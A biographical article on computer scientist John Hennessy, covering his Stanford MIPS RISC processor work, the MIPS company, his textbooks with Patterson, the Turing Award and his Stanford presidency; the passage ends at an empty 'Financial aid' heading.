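# John Hennessy's career: RISC processors, the Stanford presidency and the Alphabet board

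## From a Stony Brook doctorate to the Stanford MIPS processor, 1973–1986

John Hennessy is an American computer scientist who led one of the first projects to build a RISC processor, which uses a small set of simple instructions. He was president of Stanford University from 2000 to 2016 and has chaired the board of Alphabet, Google's parent company, since 2018. With David Patterson of the University of California, Berkeley, he wrote two standard textbooks on computer design and shared the 2017 Turing Award, the best-known prize in computer science.

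### Basic concepts

A processor's instruction set is the fixed list of basic operations it can carry out, such as adding two numbers or fetching a value from memory. Programmers usually write in a language such as C or Pascal, and a program called a compiler translates their text into these instructions. While a program runs, the processor keeps the values it is using in registers, a small number of internal storage places that it can reach much faster than memory.

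Instruction sets grew in the 1970s. The VAX, a minicomputer from Digital Equipment, had hundreds of instructions, including one that could evaluate a whole polynomial. Such machines were later called CISC, for complex instruction set computer. A VAX carried out each complex instruction as a series of small internal steps, the microcode, which it repeated every time the instruction came up.

A pipeline speeds up a processor by overlapping instructions. While the processor does the arithmetic for one instruction, it decodes the next and fetches the one after that. This overlap causes a problem when an instruction needs a result that an earlier one has not yet produced. The usual remedy is an interlock, circuitry that holds the instruction back until the result is ready.

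### From a bone scanner to microcode

Hennessy earned a bachelor's degree in electrical engineering at Villanova University, then did graduate work in computer science at the State University of New York at Stony Brook. His thesis topic came from a researcher at nearby Brookhaven National Laboratory who wanted to check the laboratory's workers for the effects of long-term, low-level radiation by scanning a finely controlled X-ray across the arm to measure bone density. Hennessy recalled in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of John Hennessy* (2007) that the control had to be accurate because a poor scanner would add to the workers' exposure, and that the microprocessors of the day were extremely primitive.

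Programmers of such devices normally wrote the processor's instructions by hand. Hennessy wanted a language in which they could state the time limits, and a compiler that would make sure the program met them. Hennessy, Kieburtz and Smith introduced the result, the Task-Oriented Microprocessor Applications Language, in *TOMAL* (1975). Richard Kieburtz and David Smith were Hennessy's doctoral advisers, according to his oral history for the Stanford Historical Society, *John Hennessy* (2019).

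A TOMAL program consists of tasks that run side by side. The programmer gives each task a priority, states how quickly the program must respond to an outside device, and describes the device so that the compiler can generate the routines that communicate with it. In *The Formal Definition of a Real-Time Language*, Hennessy and Kieburtz (1978) defined most statements by logical rules about what is true before and after each one runs. Such rules cannot express time, so they could not cover priorities or deadlines. Hennessy's 1977 thesis covered these with a second definition, a step-by-step model of an abstract machine with a scheduler and a clock. He proved the two definitions consistent for programs that obey certain constraints, and the compiler could check in advance for conditions that guaranteed those constraints.

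Stanford hired Hennessy in 1977, after he had interviewed at thirteen other universities. He first worked on compilers for the S-1, a high-performance computer that Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory was developing. He and Fred Chow, a graduate student, worked on register allocation, which determines which values a compiler keeps in registers and which go back to memory. He also tried to extend Pascal, then mainly a teaching language, for practical programming.

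Hennessy moved towards hardware through a colleague, Jim Clark, who was designing a graphics chip called the Geometry Engine. The chip needed a great deal of microcode, and Clark wanted a better way to write it. Hennessy created Slim, the Stanford Language for Implementing Microcode. Designers could use it to describe a chip's control steps in readable form, simulate them, and generate the control circuitry. The first version worked by the end of 1980, according to *Research in VLSI Systems* (Hennessy and Kailath, 1983), the final report on a US Defense Department research contract.

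Carver Mead, a pioneer of chip design at Caltech, heard Hennessy present Slim at a conference in 1981 and asked him to consult for Silicon Compilers. There Hennessy worked on the chips of the MicroVAX I, a small version of the VAX, and saw firsthand how a microcoded machine interprets complex instructions. He names this experience as a source of the MIPS idea. The MIPS project also began in early 1981, though, so it probably overlapped with the consulting work.

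### The design problem of 1981

The money came from DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, which was funding university work on very-large-scale integration (VLSI), or putting many thousands of transistors on one chip. DARPA also supported MOSIS, a service that arranged access to commercial chip factories for students and researchers. Hennessy told the Computer History Museum that DARPA's programme managers had pressed the universities to rethink old questions, and that Stanford, Berkeley, Carnegie Mellon and MIT moved faster because they shared tools and ideas.

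Hennessy and his colleagues began the project with a brainstorming class of ten or twelve graduate students. The core of the team came from that class: Thomas Gross, Norman Jouppi, Steven Przybylski and Chris Rowen. Forest Baskett, whom Hennessy describes as his mentor in those years, directed the wider VLSI research.

They set out to fit a fast 32-bit processor on a single chip, using a manufacturing process available to a university, which meant 4-micron features and one layer of metal wiring. Hennessy and the four former students described the constraints in a retrospective in Mutlu and Belgard's *Common Bonds* (2016). Microcode made sense in older machines, built from hundreds of separate packages, because logic was expensive and microcode storage was cheap. On a single chip, a transistor costs about the same whatever it does, so that advantage disappears. Long wires were awkward to route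 with one metal layer, which favoured simple, regular layouts. The chip's size was also fixed, so adding one feature meant leaving out another.

The team aimed for 2 million instructions per second from a 4 MHz clock, enough for one circuit board to match a cabinet-sized computer. The name MIPS came partly from this goal, since it was already the abbreviation for "million instructions per second", though engineers also joked that it stood for "meaningless indicator of processor speed". The team settled on Microprocessor without Interlocked Pipeline Stages as the full name.

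### What the team moved into software

Hennessy's group knew more about compilers than about processors, and this shaped most of the design. Many computer architects at the time wanted to bring hardware closer to programming languages, but the Stanford group instead brought the compiler down to the level of the hardware. A microcoded machine breaks a complex instruction into small steps each time it runs one. A compiler can do the same work once, before the program runs, and Hennessy, Jouppi and colleagues (1982) made this their main argument for simple instructions in *MIPS*. They conceded that software is not necessarily easier to build than hardware. But simple hardware was valuable on a small chip, because extra circuits take up space, lengthen the wires and slow down everything else.

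The instructions were therefore close to microcode. All of them were 32 bits long and took the same time. Only load and store instructions could reach memory, and arithmetic worked only on the chip's sixteen registers. If a program uses a value several times, a good compiler keeps it in a register to avoid fetching it again. Hennessy's earlier work with Chow gave the team confidence that a compiler could do this well.

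A single instruction word could also hold two unrelated operations, such as a load and an addition. This was meant to keep every part of the chip busy on every cycle, but it made the instruction set less tidy than Berkeley's. The 1982 paper states that performance took priority over a clean instruction set.

The team's boldest step was leaving out the interlocks. Interlock circuits are irregular, need connections to many parts of the chip, and slightly delay every instruction, even those that never have to wait. Instead, a program called the reorganizer rearranged the compiler's output so that no instruction used a result before it was ready.

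An example shows what the reorganizer had to do. In a simplified pipeline, a loaded value arrives one instruction too late for the instruction directly after the load. Memory location A holds 7. Register R1 holds an old value, 2, R2 holds 10, and R5 holds 5. The program should load A into R1, add R1 and R2 to give R3, and subtract 1 from R5 to give R4.

| Step | As written | With a no-op | Reordered |
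|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | load R1 from A | load R1 from A | load R1 from A |
| 2 | R3 = R1 + R2 | no-op | R4 = R5 − 1 |
| 3 | R4 = R5 − 1 | R3 = R1 + R2 | R3 = R1 + R2 |
| 4 | | R4 = R5 − 1 | |
| Value of R3 | 12 (wrong) | 17 | 17 |

In the first version, the addition uses the old value, 2, and produces 12. Nothing on the chip detects the mistake. In the second, a no-op, an instruction that does nothing, gives the load time to finish. This adds the same one-step delay as an interlock would and makes the program slightly longer. In the third, the reorganizer avoids both the delay and the extra instruction by moving the subtraction into the gap, which is safe because the subtraction does not involve R1, R2 or R3.

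Real programs have many such dependencies, and finding the best order is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. The reorganizer therefore used rules of thumb. It charted which instructions depended on which, listed those that were ready to run, and chose one that would pack well with the previous instruction and leave few no-ops later. Reordering alone made code 5–10% faster than code that used no-ops to wait. Jumps caused a similar problem, because the processor had already fetched the next instruction by the time a jump took effect. Putting a useful instruction in the position after the jump saved 10–20% in space and time on the jump instructions.

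### The 1982 figures and the finished chip

When the paper appeared, the team had a simulator and some test chips but no complete processor. Hennessy and colleagues compared the results they expected with those of the Motorola 68000, a leading commercial microprocessor. The test program was Puzzle, an informal, compute-intensive benchmark by Baskett. They compiled a C version for both machines using versions of the same basic compiler, without optimisation or register allocation.

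| | Motorola 68000 | Stanford MIPS (projected) |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 65,000 | 25,000 |
| Clock speed | 8 MHz | 8 MHz |
| Instructions in the program | 1,300 | 647 |
| Size of the program in bytes | 5,360 | 2,588 |

The instruction count is surprising, because a program should need more instructions when each one is simpler. Packing two operations into one word probably explains part of it. The team put the speed of MIPS on Puzzle at about 2 million instructions per second. The evidence was thin, since it rested on one small program and one of the two machines did not yet exist. Some conditions did favour the 68000, which was made with a better manufacturing process and used 16-bit values in the test where MIPS used 32-bit ones. Switching off register allocation also removed one of the things the MIPS design relied on most.

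By June 1983, Hennessy and Kailath reported to DARPA, the group had compilers for C, Pascal and Fortran, as well as the reorganizer, an assembler and a simulator. The hardware team had divided the processor into six test chips so that they could try each major part before making the whole. The first chip was the register file. In the 4-micron version, every part of the circuit worked in at least one of ten samples, but no sample worked completely. A 3-micron version produced no working parts.

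Speed was a bigger worry. Jouppi had written a program called TV that estimated how fast a chip layout could run. For the first full version of MIPS, it predicted a clock cycle four times longer than the goal. The team made extensive changes and cut the cycle to about twice the goal. This may be why the 1982 comparison gives an 8 MHz clock and the later retrospective gives a 4 MHz one, although the team's own accounts do not make this connection. After about three months of checking, the team sent the complete design to MOSIS and to Stanford's fabrication laboratory.

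Working processors came back from MOSIS in early 1984, and on 20 February one of them completed its first program, which solved the puzzle of placing eight queens on a chessboard so that none attacks another. The chips ran at the speed the team had expected from the 4-micron design, but they were made with a finer 3-micron process, which helped somewhat.

### The IBM 801 and Berkeley RISC

IBM and Berkeley both started similar projects before Stanford. John Cocke and George Radin started the 801 project at IBM in 1975, and it produced a fast minicomputer with a simple instruction set and an advanced compiler. Little reliable information about it reached universities until 1982. Patterson's RISC project at Berkeley, which gave the approach its name, predates MIPS by about nine months, according to the retrospective in Mutlu and Belgard. Patterson and Sequin (1982) credited the supercomputer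 designer Seymour Cray with combining simple instructions and sophisticated pipelines for fifteen years before them.

It is less clear how much the Stanford group knew about the others' work. Hennessy told a project group at Stanford University that his team at first knew nothing about Berkeley's work and knew only that IBM's involved many registers and a simple architecture. One of his students had spent a summer at the IBM laboratory. In the 2007 interview, however, he said that they "certainly had seen" the Berkeley papers. Both accounts can be true if they describe different months. The Stanford and Berkeley groups soon began to visit each other, and the MIPS papers cite Berkeley's work from 1981 onwards.

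The two university projects differed most in how they handled procedure calls, the points at which one part of a program hands over to another. Patterson and Sequin measured programs in Pascal and C and estimated that calls and returns caused about 45% of all memory traffic, mostly from saving and restoring registers. To reduce this traffic, they designed RISC I's hardware to give each procedure its own "window" onto a large set of registers. Neighbouring windows overlapped so that values could pass between them without copying. Ordinary compilers needed little change to use this design.

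Hennessy thought that procedure calls were slow because registers were poorly allocated, and that a better compiler would speed them up without special circuits. He believed the Berkeley group chose register windows because it had no strong compiler background. Hennessy was a rival, but his account fits the Berkeley group's own statement that RISC I relied on traditional compiler technology and the 801 on a traditional set of registers. MIPS was closer to the 801 in this respect.

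Berkeley left some pipeline problems to software. The RISC I compiler filled the gap after a jump with a no-op or a useful instruction, much as the MIPS reorganizer did. For loads, RISC I allowed a second cycle. MIPS went further than Berkeley by making the compiler responsible for the timing of ordinary data, which is its most distinctive feature. None of the groups could yet explain convincingly why simple instructions performed better, and an explanation in terms of cycles per instruction came some years later.

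### Later judgements

In the 2016 retrospective, Hennessy and his former students stood by their method more than by particular features. They still thought they had been right to write the compilers before the hardware design was final and to test proposed changes by running programs. They also pointed out that MIPS had shown a university could design a fast chip without owning a factory. Commercial foundries began to offer the same arrangement a few years later, and companies emerged that designed chips and relied on foundries to make them.

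They were more critical of their benchmarks, which were tiny and contained no significant operating-system code. As a result, the team had concentrated on compiled programs and paid too little attention to operating-system support and the processor's connection to memory.

Stanford MIPS could address memory only in words of four bytes. To change one character of a text, a program had to load the whole word, insert the character and store the word again. Addressing only whole words kept the path to memory short and fast. The retrospective calls the decision "probably correct" for a research chip, but every descendant of the design, starting with the commercial version, could address single bytes. John Mashey, who worked on that version, notes in *MIPS ISAs & Other Features* (2017) that Hennessy changed his mind on the point.

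The team later described leaving out interlocks as a trade-off for the technology of the time. The omission caused a compatibility problem, because once the reorganizer has arranged a program for one pipeline, the finished program has that pipeline's delays built into it. The 1982 paper treated the code that went into the reorganizer as the true MIPS instruction set, so each new chip could have its own reorganizer. That works in a laboratory where everyone can recompile, but software companies sell finished programs, which their customers keep for years. Mashey counts the gap after loads, which the first commercial chips inherited, among the real mistakes of the design, and thinks it might have been better to start with interlocks.

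Stanford's next chip, MIPS-X, still used the reorganizer. Chow and Horowitz describe its deeper pipeline and much simpler instruction set in *Architectural Tradeoffs in the Design of MIPS-X* (1987).

### DASH

Hennessy later researched computers with many processors at Stanford, and the best-known result was a machine called DASH. In such a computer, each processor keeps copies of the data it is using in its own small, fast memory, called a cache. When one processor changes a value, the copies in other caches become out of date. Small machines can solve this by broadcasting every change to all processors, but the traffic becomes too heavy as processors are added. DASH divided its shared memory among the processors and kept a directory of which caches held a copy of each block, so a processor that changed a value had to notify only those caches.

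## The MIPS company, the textbooks and the Turing Award

Hennessy had not planned to start a company. His group had finished the Stanford processor and published its papers, and he assumed that engineers in industry would read them and build similar machines, an assumption he described to the Computer History Museum as naive. Digital Equipment's researchers in Palo Alto built an experimental RISC machine called Titan, but even they struggled to get the company in Massachusetts to accept the results.

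### Founding MIPS Computer Systems

Gordon Bell, who had overseen development of the VAX at Digital, told the Stanford group that the technology would go unused unless they invested in it themselves and started a company. He also suggested Skip Stritter, who had worked on the Motorola 68000, as a co-founder. The third founder, John Moussouris, was already working in Hennessy's laboratory on a sabbatical from IBM. The company dates from August 1984, according to *BUSINESS PEOPLE; Data General Executive Joins MIPS Computer* (Cuff and Fisher, 1987).

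Hennessy calls the business plan "naïve and embarrassing". It was a set of hand-drawn slides showing how long the design would take and how much money it needed, with no market analysis, profit margins or expected return. The founders told investors that the technology would eventually sweep the industry and that they needed help with the business side. Many firms turned them down, some because of a conflict of interest. The company had no chief executive, and Hennessy said openly that he was only taking leave from Stanford and would return. Mayfield Fund, which had already backed Jim Clark's company, Silicon Graphics, agreed to invest.

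Hennessy's leave ran from 1984 to 1985, according to SiliconANGLE (2018). As part of his job, he went on cold sales calls with Steve Blank, who handled marketing, and made the technical case for RISC to computer makers.

One early call was to Prime Computer, a minicomputer maker with good software and outdated hardware. Less than six months after MIPS was founded, Prime signed a memorandum of understanding for a processor board. The Stanford work was still far from a product because it had no real operating system and its compiler could not handle large programs. MIPS redesigned the instruction set, found a chip manufacturer, and hired Larry Weber to run compilers and John Mashey to run operating systems. Near the end, Hennessy wrote test code himself because he worried that the team had not covered every case. An engineer flew out with the sample board at Christmas 1985, found Prime closed,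 and left a note. MIPS counted the delivery as on time.

### Running out of money

By mid-1986 Hennessy was back at Stanford and consulting for MIPS about one day a week, and the company was shipping machines that customers could use for evaluation but not much else. In the Computer History Museum's *MIPS Oral History Panel* (2011), Bob Miller, who became chief executive in April 1987, recalled that MIPS had shipped about $1 million of equipment in the last quarter of 1986 and that nearly all of it came back in the next quarter. Silicon Graphics kept about thirty processors, which it had bought for roughly $800 each. The controller had written cheques he did not dare to send, and he showed Miller a wastepaper basket full of them.

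As a senior executive at Data General, Miller had cancelled a project to use MIPS chips because they had almost no software. Hennessy and Stritter recruited him anyway, and he changed how the company made money.

Until then MIPS had paid chip factories to make its processors and then tried to sell them, so it bore the cost when many of the chips were faulty. Under Miller it licensed the design to semiconductor companies, which made and sold the chips themselves and paid MIPS an initial fee and a royalty on each sale. The first licensees signed at the end of 1987 and typically paid $1–2 million. The licensees had a reason to use their best manufacturing processes and their own sales staff. They all had to make the same standard chip, so a computer maker could buy it from several suppliers instead of depending on a small, shaky company.

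Digital's decision to use the chips was decisive for MIPS. Mashey recalled that Digital sent engineers to inspect MIPS, and that they concluded they could design equally good chips but would need years to match the software. Their conclusion supports Hennessy's early bet on compilers better than any benchmark from the Stanford period, because it came from a competitor's engineers, who had reason to prefer their own work. Digital launched its MIPS-based workstations in January 1989. Miller remembered charging NEC and Toshiba $10 million for licences after that. The figure is a recollection from more than twenty years later, and some of the panel's other numbers are wrong.

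### Systems, bipolar chips and 64 bits

MIPS went public at the end of 1989. Miller recalled annual revenue of about $200 million at the time, which looks too high because Tech Monitor, a computer trade news service, reported $169 million for all of 1991. By then, three decisions had begun to lose the company money or slow it down.

MIPS chose to sell complete computers. Hennessy thought the company had to be able to build a whole system to prove that its processors and compilers worked, which required about as many engineers as a computer manufacturer would need. Selling the systems brought in revenue but also made MIPS compete with customers such as Silicon Graphics. *MIPS and Silicon Graphics Merge* (Slater, 1992) described a respected chip-design group that was financially small beside a "lackluster" systems business. Because of its staffing and overheads, MIPS depended on the systems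 business to survive.

MIPS also built a processor using emitter-coupled logic (ECL), a type of bipolar circuit. ECL switched faster than the CMOS circuits in ordinary microprocessors but used more power. MIPS bought a company that was working with a new, lower-power version, and launched an ECL processor, the R6000, in late 1989, as Tech Monitor reported. The only supplier was a start-up, and the technology fell short of MIPS's expectations. CMOS improved so quickly that ECL soon lost its advantage. Hennessy said the R6000 won a few important sales that helped the company reach its public offering. But MIPS built only one generation of these machines, and the work took engineers away from its next main processor, the R4000. In hindsight, he would have gone straight to the R4000.

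The third decision was to make the R4000 a 64-bit chip. A 32-bit address can refer to at most 4 gigabytes of memory. Few computers had close to that much, but memory prices were falling, and Hennessy expected programs to need more. He also knew that operating systems and compilers would take years to catch up with new hardware, so the company should start early. The design had to run existing 32-bit programs with little loss of speed.

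The company's veterans disagree about who wanted the 64-bit design. Miller said he gave way after a meeting in which Bill Gates told him and Hennessy that Microsoft would put Windows NT on the chip if it had 64 bits. Mashey contradicted him on the spot, saying the engineers had been discussing a 64-bit design since 1988. The two accounts could both be true if the engineers had already decided on 64 bits by the time Gates's offer persuaded Miller.

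The R4000 was about a year late, and MIPS announced its availability only in October 1991, according to the Los Angeles Times' *TECHNOLOGY* (1991). In an editorial, Slater (1992) reported the company's estimate that 64 bits accounted for six months of the delay. He blamed the rest on support for several kinds of cache, many bus designs and multiprocessor machines, all of which different customers had asked for. Slater thought a plain 32-bit version could have been in production by the end of 1990 and would have had a much better chance in personal computers. He is probably right about PCs, although his argument assumes that MIPS had enough engineers for two projects, and he himself says it did not. The 64-bit design did help MIPS elsewhere. Hennessy credits it with attracting Nintendo, whose games needed to move data quickly, and Mashey used it to help persuade the network equipment maker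 Cisco.

### The sale to Silicon Graphics

In 1991 MIPS tried to make its design an industry standard through a consortium called the Advanced Computing Environment (ACE). By Miller's count, ACE grew to about 100 companies, including Microsoft, Digital and Compaq. It made MIPS a direct challenger to Intel. The alliance soon weakened as Digital announced a competing processor, Alpha, and Compaq ended its partnership with Silicon Graphics.

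Tech Monitor reported that MIPS lost $597,000 in the second quarter of 1991 and cut executives' pay by 10–20%. It then made a $2.5 million profit in the last quarter and had $50 million in the bank, according to Slater, who rejected press suggestions that the company was close to bankruptcy. Silicon Graphics used MIPS-designed chips in all its products and worried that a competitor might buy MIPS.

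Silicon Graphics announced its offer for MIPS on 12 March 1992. Published prices differ widely because it was an exchange of shares, and both the share price and the terms changed before the deal closed.

| Stage in 1992 | Silicon Graphics shares for each MIPS share | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement | 0.61 | $406 million |
| After Silicon Graphics' shares fell | 0.61 | $334 million |
| After new terms in April | 0.52 | $231 million |

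Tech Monitor gave the first value and, soon afterwards, the second. Diagnostic Imaging's *Silicon Graphics builds focus on OEMs* (1992) reported the new exchange rate. The last value comes from a Business Week chronology, *A GROWING CIRCLE OF FRIENDS*. With about 25 million MIPS shares, that value implies a Silicon Graphics share price of around $18, a plausible further drop from $21.875 in March. The Computer History Museum's *What Happened on June 29th* dates the merger to 29 June but values it at $333 million, which fits the March terms. The $450 million price that Miller accepted in the panel interview doesn't fit any of these values.

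MIPS's results worsened while the deal was pending. Tech Monitor reported that the company lost $12.7 million in the first quarter of 1992 on sales of $23.7 million, 46% less than a year before. Revenue from technology licences fell from $16.2 million to $2.5 million. The company said that customers had mainly put off orders and licences because of the merger. MIPS had an interest in blaming the merger, which was announced less than three weeks before the quarter ended, but large deals often close in those last weeks, so the announcement could have delayed some. Shareholders also sued over how the company had recorded licence revenue in 1991. A federal judge ruled for all the defendants in 1994, according to *Federal Court Ends Mips' Securities Litigation*.

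Hennessy co-founded a second chip company, Atheros, in 1998 with Teresa Meng, a Stanford colleague. It made wireless networking chips, and Qualcomm bought it in 2011 for about $3.1 billion.

### The performance equation

The company's early years also gave Hennessy the explanation for RISC's speed that both university groups had lacked. It rests on a simple equation:

run time = instructions × CPI × cycle time

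The first term is the number of instructions the processor carries out to run the program. CPI, or cycles per instruction, is the average number of clock ticks each one takes, and cycle time is the length of a tick. Critics of RISC could point out that simple instructions raise the instruction count, so its supporters needed to show that CPI fell by more.

They could do this once Douglas Clark and his colleagues at Digital had measured a VAX and found that it averaged about ten cycles per instruction. Hennessy believes that with this figure he could have sold the RISC idea earlier. The following illustrative example assumes that both processors run at 10 MHz.

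| | CISC processor | RISC processor |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions carried out | 1,000,000 | 1,500,000 |
| CPI | 10 | 2 |
| Total cycles | 10,000,000 | 3,000,000 |
| Run time | 1.0 second | 0.3 seconds |

The RISC processor executes 1.5 times as many instructions but still finishes 3.3 times faster. At these CPIs, it would lose its advantage only if it needed five times as many instructions as the other processor.

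Dileep Bhandarkar and Clark, both of Digital, tested the argument on real machines in *Performance from Architecture* (1991). They chose a VAX 8700 and a MIPS M/2000 because the two had similar internal organisation, and ran nine of the ten SPEC benchmark programs on them. The MIPS machine executed about twice as many instructions on average, but the VAX needed almost six times as many cycles for each one. Overall, the VAX used 2.7 times as many cycles per program, and the ratio for individual programs ranged from just under two to almost four.

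This is much stronger evidence than the single small program in the 1982 Stanford paper. The researchers worked for the company that made the VAX, and they counted cycles, which removed clock speed from the comparison. However, they could not fully separate the effect of the instruction set from that of the compilers, and a good compiler was part of what MIPS was selling. The result is also specific to the VAX, an unusually complex design, and to processors of that generation. Hennessy acknowledges that VAX defenders could have answered that they would build a version with a low CPI, but says they never quite managed it.

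### Two textbooks

Hennessy and Patterson began writing *Computer Architecture: A Quantitative Approach* in the late 1980s, while Hennessy was still consulting for MIPS. Many graduate courses used collections of research papers, which had no common terminology. The existing textbooks mostly summarized such papers, and Hennessy called them "supermarket books" because they took one design from column A and one from column B. He and Patterson wanted to teach students to choose between designs by measuring them, starting from the performance equation.

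They took time off from their universities to work at Digital's Western Research Laboratory in Palo Alto, which Hennessy's former mentor, Forest Baskett, ran. They released the book in stages, much as a company releases software. Students at Stanford and Berkeley first used a set of notes. Then came an "alpha" version, for which the two sent each other chapters as late as the day before one of them had to teach the material. A paperback "beta" went to instructors elsewhere, and outside reviewers commented on the chapters. Hennessy said the partnership worked because each pushed the other to do extra work, such as adding an example that a section clearly needed.

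They chose the publisher Morgan Kaufmann partly because it agreed to start producing the early chapters while they were still writing the later ones. Other publishers refused, since most authors deliver late. Hennessy thought a six-month delay could leave a computer book out of date.

The book appeared in 1990 and quickly became the standard graduate text. Two leading advocates of RISC wrote it, one of whom had a commercial interest in RISC, and its teaching examples used DLX, an invented instruction set that closely resembled MIPS. But the method itself does not favour either side, because any engineer, including Intel's designers, can put figures for any processor into the equation.

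*Computer Organization and Design*, first published in 1994, is for undergraduates. It explains how a computer works, from the instructions a compiler produces down to the circuits that carry them out. The earlier book assumes this knowledge and concentrates on comparing designs. The undergraduate book taught the MIPS instruction set, so many students learned MIPS long after workstations had stopped using it. Later versions covered Arm and RISC-V.

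### The Turing Award and the 99% figure

The Association for Computing Machinery announced on 21 March 2018 that Hennessy and Patterson would share the 2017 Turing Award. It cited them for "a systematic, quantitative approach to the design and evaluation of computer architectures" and its lasting effect on the microprocessor industry. The citation emphasises this method over either university's chip, which is fair to the earlier work at IBM.

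Hennessy and Patterson gave their Turing lecture, *A New Golden Age for Computer Architecture*, in Los Angeles on 4 June 2018. They argued that general-purpose processors had almost stopped getting faster, because smaller transistors no longer saved as much power, and that designers should build processors for particular kinds of work. They also called for better security, open instruction sets and cheaper ways to develop chips. One of their examples was a matrix multiplication program written in Python, which is convenient for programmers but slow to run. Rewriting the program in C made it 47 times faster. Also using all the processor's cores, its caches and its special instructions for handling many numbers at once made it more than 62,000 times faster than the Python version.

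The award announcement also stated that 99% of the more than 16 billion microprocessors made each year are RISC processors. This is roughly true as a count of chips. However, the research firms Gartner and IDC each counted about 260 million PCs shipped in 2017, nearly all with CISC processors of Intel's x86 family, and these alone would bring the RISC share down to about 98%. In the published version of their lecture, Hennessy and Patterson gave a RISC total of 20 billion and applied the 99% only to 32-bit and 64-bit processors, which makes the figure easier to defend. But a controller in a household appliance still counts the same as a processor in a large server, so the figure gives little idea of each family's share of sales or computing work.

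Most of these chips are Arm designs. Arm reported that its licensees shipped about 15 billion chips in 2015, while the MIPS veterans put their architecture's volume at about 500 million a year in 2011. Arm began at the British company Acorn, whose engineers drew on Berkeley's RISC papers. The 99% therefore reflects the success of an idea that several groups developed, and Hennessy's own design accounts for only a small part of that share.

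In PCs and servers, x86 survived by adopting much of the RISC approach internally. Starting with the Pentium Pro in 1995, Intel's main processors translated x86 instructions into simpler operations as a program ran, then sent these through a fast pipeline. The translation used transistors and power, but its share of both shrank as chips grew. Customers could keep their existing software, and Intel's huge sales paid for design teams that MIPS could not match. By 1992, as Slater noted at the time, competition between makers of x86 chips had also pushed prices down, which reduced the price advantage that MIPS was counting on.

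### What happened to the MIPS architecture

Silicon Graphics gave up on its own high-end processors in 1998. Gwennap (1998) reported that it had cancelled the next MIPS design and all later ones, would switch to Intel's processors, and would spin off the MIPS group. By then the architecture was doing well in embedded products, which are devices with a built-in processor, such as printers and game consoles. MIPS had collected royalties on more than 48 million chips in 1997. But the group depended heavily on Nintendo, which accounted directly or indirectly for 76% of its revenue that year, according to the prospectus (Turley, 1998).

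MIPS remained independent until Imagination Technologies, a British chip designer, bought it for $100 million in 2013. Tallwood Venture Capital bought it for $65 million in 2017, and Wave Computing acquired it in 2018 (Rickard, 2021, *The Puzzling Corporate Archaeology of MIPS*). Wave filed for bankruptcy in 2020. When MIPS emerged from bankruptcy in 2021, it announced that its future processors would use RISC-V, an open instruction set from Patterson's university, Berkeley, that anyone may use without a licence fee. GlobalFoundries, a contract chip manufacturer, bought MIPS in 2025.

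## Running Stanford and founding the Knight-Hennessy Scholars

Hennessy's administrative career began while MIPS was still an independent company, with his directorship of Stanford's Computer Systems Laboratory from 1989 to 1993. The laboratory was run jointly by the electrical engineering and computer science departments. He became chair of computer science in 1994 and dean of the School of Engineering in 1996, according to Stanford Magazine's *Favorite Son* (2000). The contents list of Hennessy's 2019 oral history gives 1990 as the year he became chair, but this is probably a mistake. In *An Interview with Stanford University President John Hennessy*, Patterson counts seven years from department chair to president, which roughly fits 1994 but not 1990.

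As dean, Hennessy merged three departments into one, management science and engineering. He became provost in July 1999, succeeding Condoleezza Rice. A few months later Jim Clark, his old colleague from the Geometry Engine project, pledged $150 million for a centre for biological engineering and sciences. Hennessy had helped arrange the gift, the largest since the university's founding grant, and it impressed the presidential search committee, which chose him from 500 nominees. He was president from 1 September 2000 to 31 August 2016.

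### What a president and a provost decide

A provost is a university's chief academic and budget officer, who divides money among the schools and works with their deans on appointments and programmes. The president sets the general direction, raises money, and answers to the trustees.

A Stanford president has little discretion. Hennessy told The Stanford Daily (*Hennessy's term as President comes to close*, 2016) that Stanford could spend only 0.25% of its resources each year on new initiatives. Investment decisions went through the trustees and curriculum changes through the Faculty Senate. In his last academic year, students held a five-day sit-in outside his office to demand that Stanford sell its oil and gas investments. He replied that a university does good mainly through teaching and research.

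Hennessy chose John Etchemendy, a philosopher, as provost, and the two worked together for all sixteen years of Hennessy's presidency. They made the large decisions jointly, and Etchemendy usually explained the budget to the campus. Hennessy sometimes wrote an angry email and sent it first to Etchemendy, who would tell him that he was right but should not send it.

Hennessy could still settle a dispute quickly. When the physicist Steven Chu was a department chair, he and another administrator deadlocked over who should control a major project. Chu recalled in Stanford Magazine's *Where He Took Us* (2016) that Hennessy called both men in, heard them out, sided with Chu and won the other man's cooperation in the same meeting.

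### Interdisciplinary research and the Stanford Challenge

Hennessy and Etchemendy started by surveying what the university needed. At a trustees' meeting, Walter Hewlett told them to ask instead what the world needed. Etchemendy said in Stanford Report's *Hennessy, Etchemendy look back on 16 years of leadership at Stanford* (2023) that the advice changed their thinking considerably.

By 2004 Hennessy had decided to focus on research that crossed departments. He told Roberta Katz, who later became associate vice president for strategic planning, that Stanford had made a huge bet on engineering, science and medicine in the 1950s and should now make an equally big one. Solving problems such as unsafe drinking water takes engineers, doctors and political scientists, but universities hire and spend by department. Some deans did not want to share resources, and some professors valued theory above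 work on practical problems. Etchemendy remembered two or three years of meetings that kept returning to the same points.

Hennessy and Etchemendy needed faculty support for any new institute, so they relied on incentives more than orders. They offered research grants for joint projects, set up institutes for energy and the environment, and put up buildings for several departments to share. Stanford also created a bioengineering department, its first to belong to two schools, Engineering and Medicine.

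In 2007 Hennessy was recruiting the neurobiologist Carla Shatz to run Bio-X, the joint biology and engineering programme whose building Clark's gift had helped to fund. He asked her to find out what the programme had achieved and whether Stanford should continue it. She took the job, and he funded the programme's research grants while she planned for it to support itself.

The money for the wider plan came from the Stanford Challenge, a five-year fundraising campaign that began in late 2006. Its main themes were human health, the environment and international affairs, and the planners added school education and the arts. The campaign raised $6.2 billion, 44% more than its goal of $4.3 billion. Over Hennessy's whole presidency, Stanford raised $13 billion and carried out more than 70 building projects, including a new Science and Engineering Quad.

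Hennessy wanted to strengthen the arts, which were a weak point at Stanford. The violinist Itzhak Perlman had told him after a concert that Stanford was a great university with terrible performance facilities, and Hennessy repeated the remark to donors. Peter and Helen Bing gave $50 million towards a concert hall, which opened in January 2013. The chair of the music department said student musicians could not hear one another in the old auditorium. A museum for the Anderson collection of modern American art followed in 2014, and a building for the art department in 2015.

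The reorganisation's effect on research is harder to measure. Hennessy said that the bioengineering department was among the country's top five or ten within a decade, and Shatz said that no other American university had anything like Bio-X, but both had reason to judge the reorganisation favourably. The campaign total shows that donors liked the plan, and several of the institutes have outlasted his presidency.

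### Financial aid

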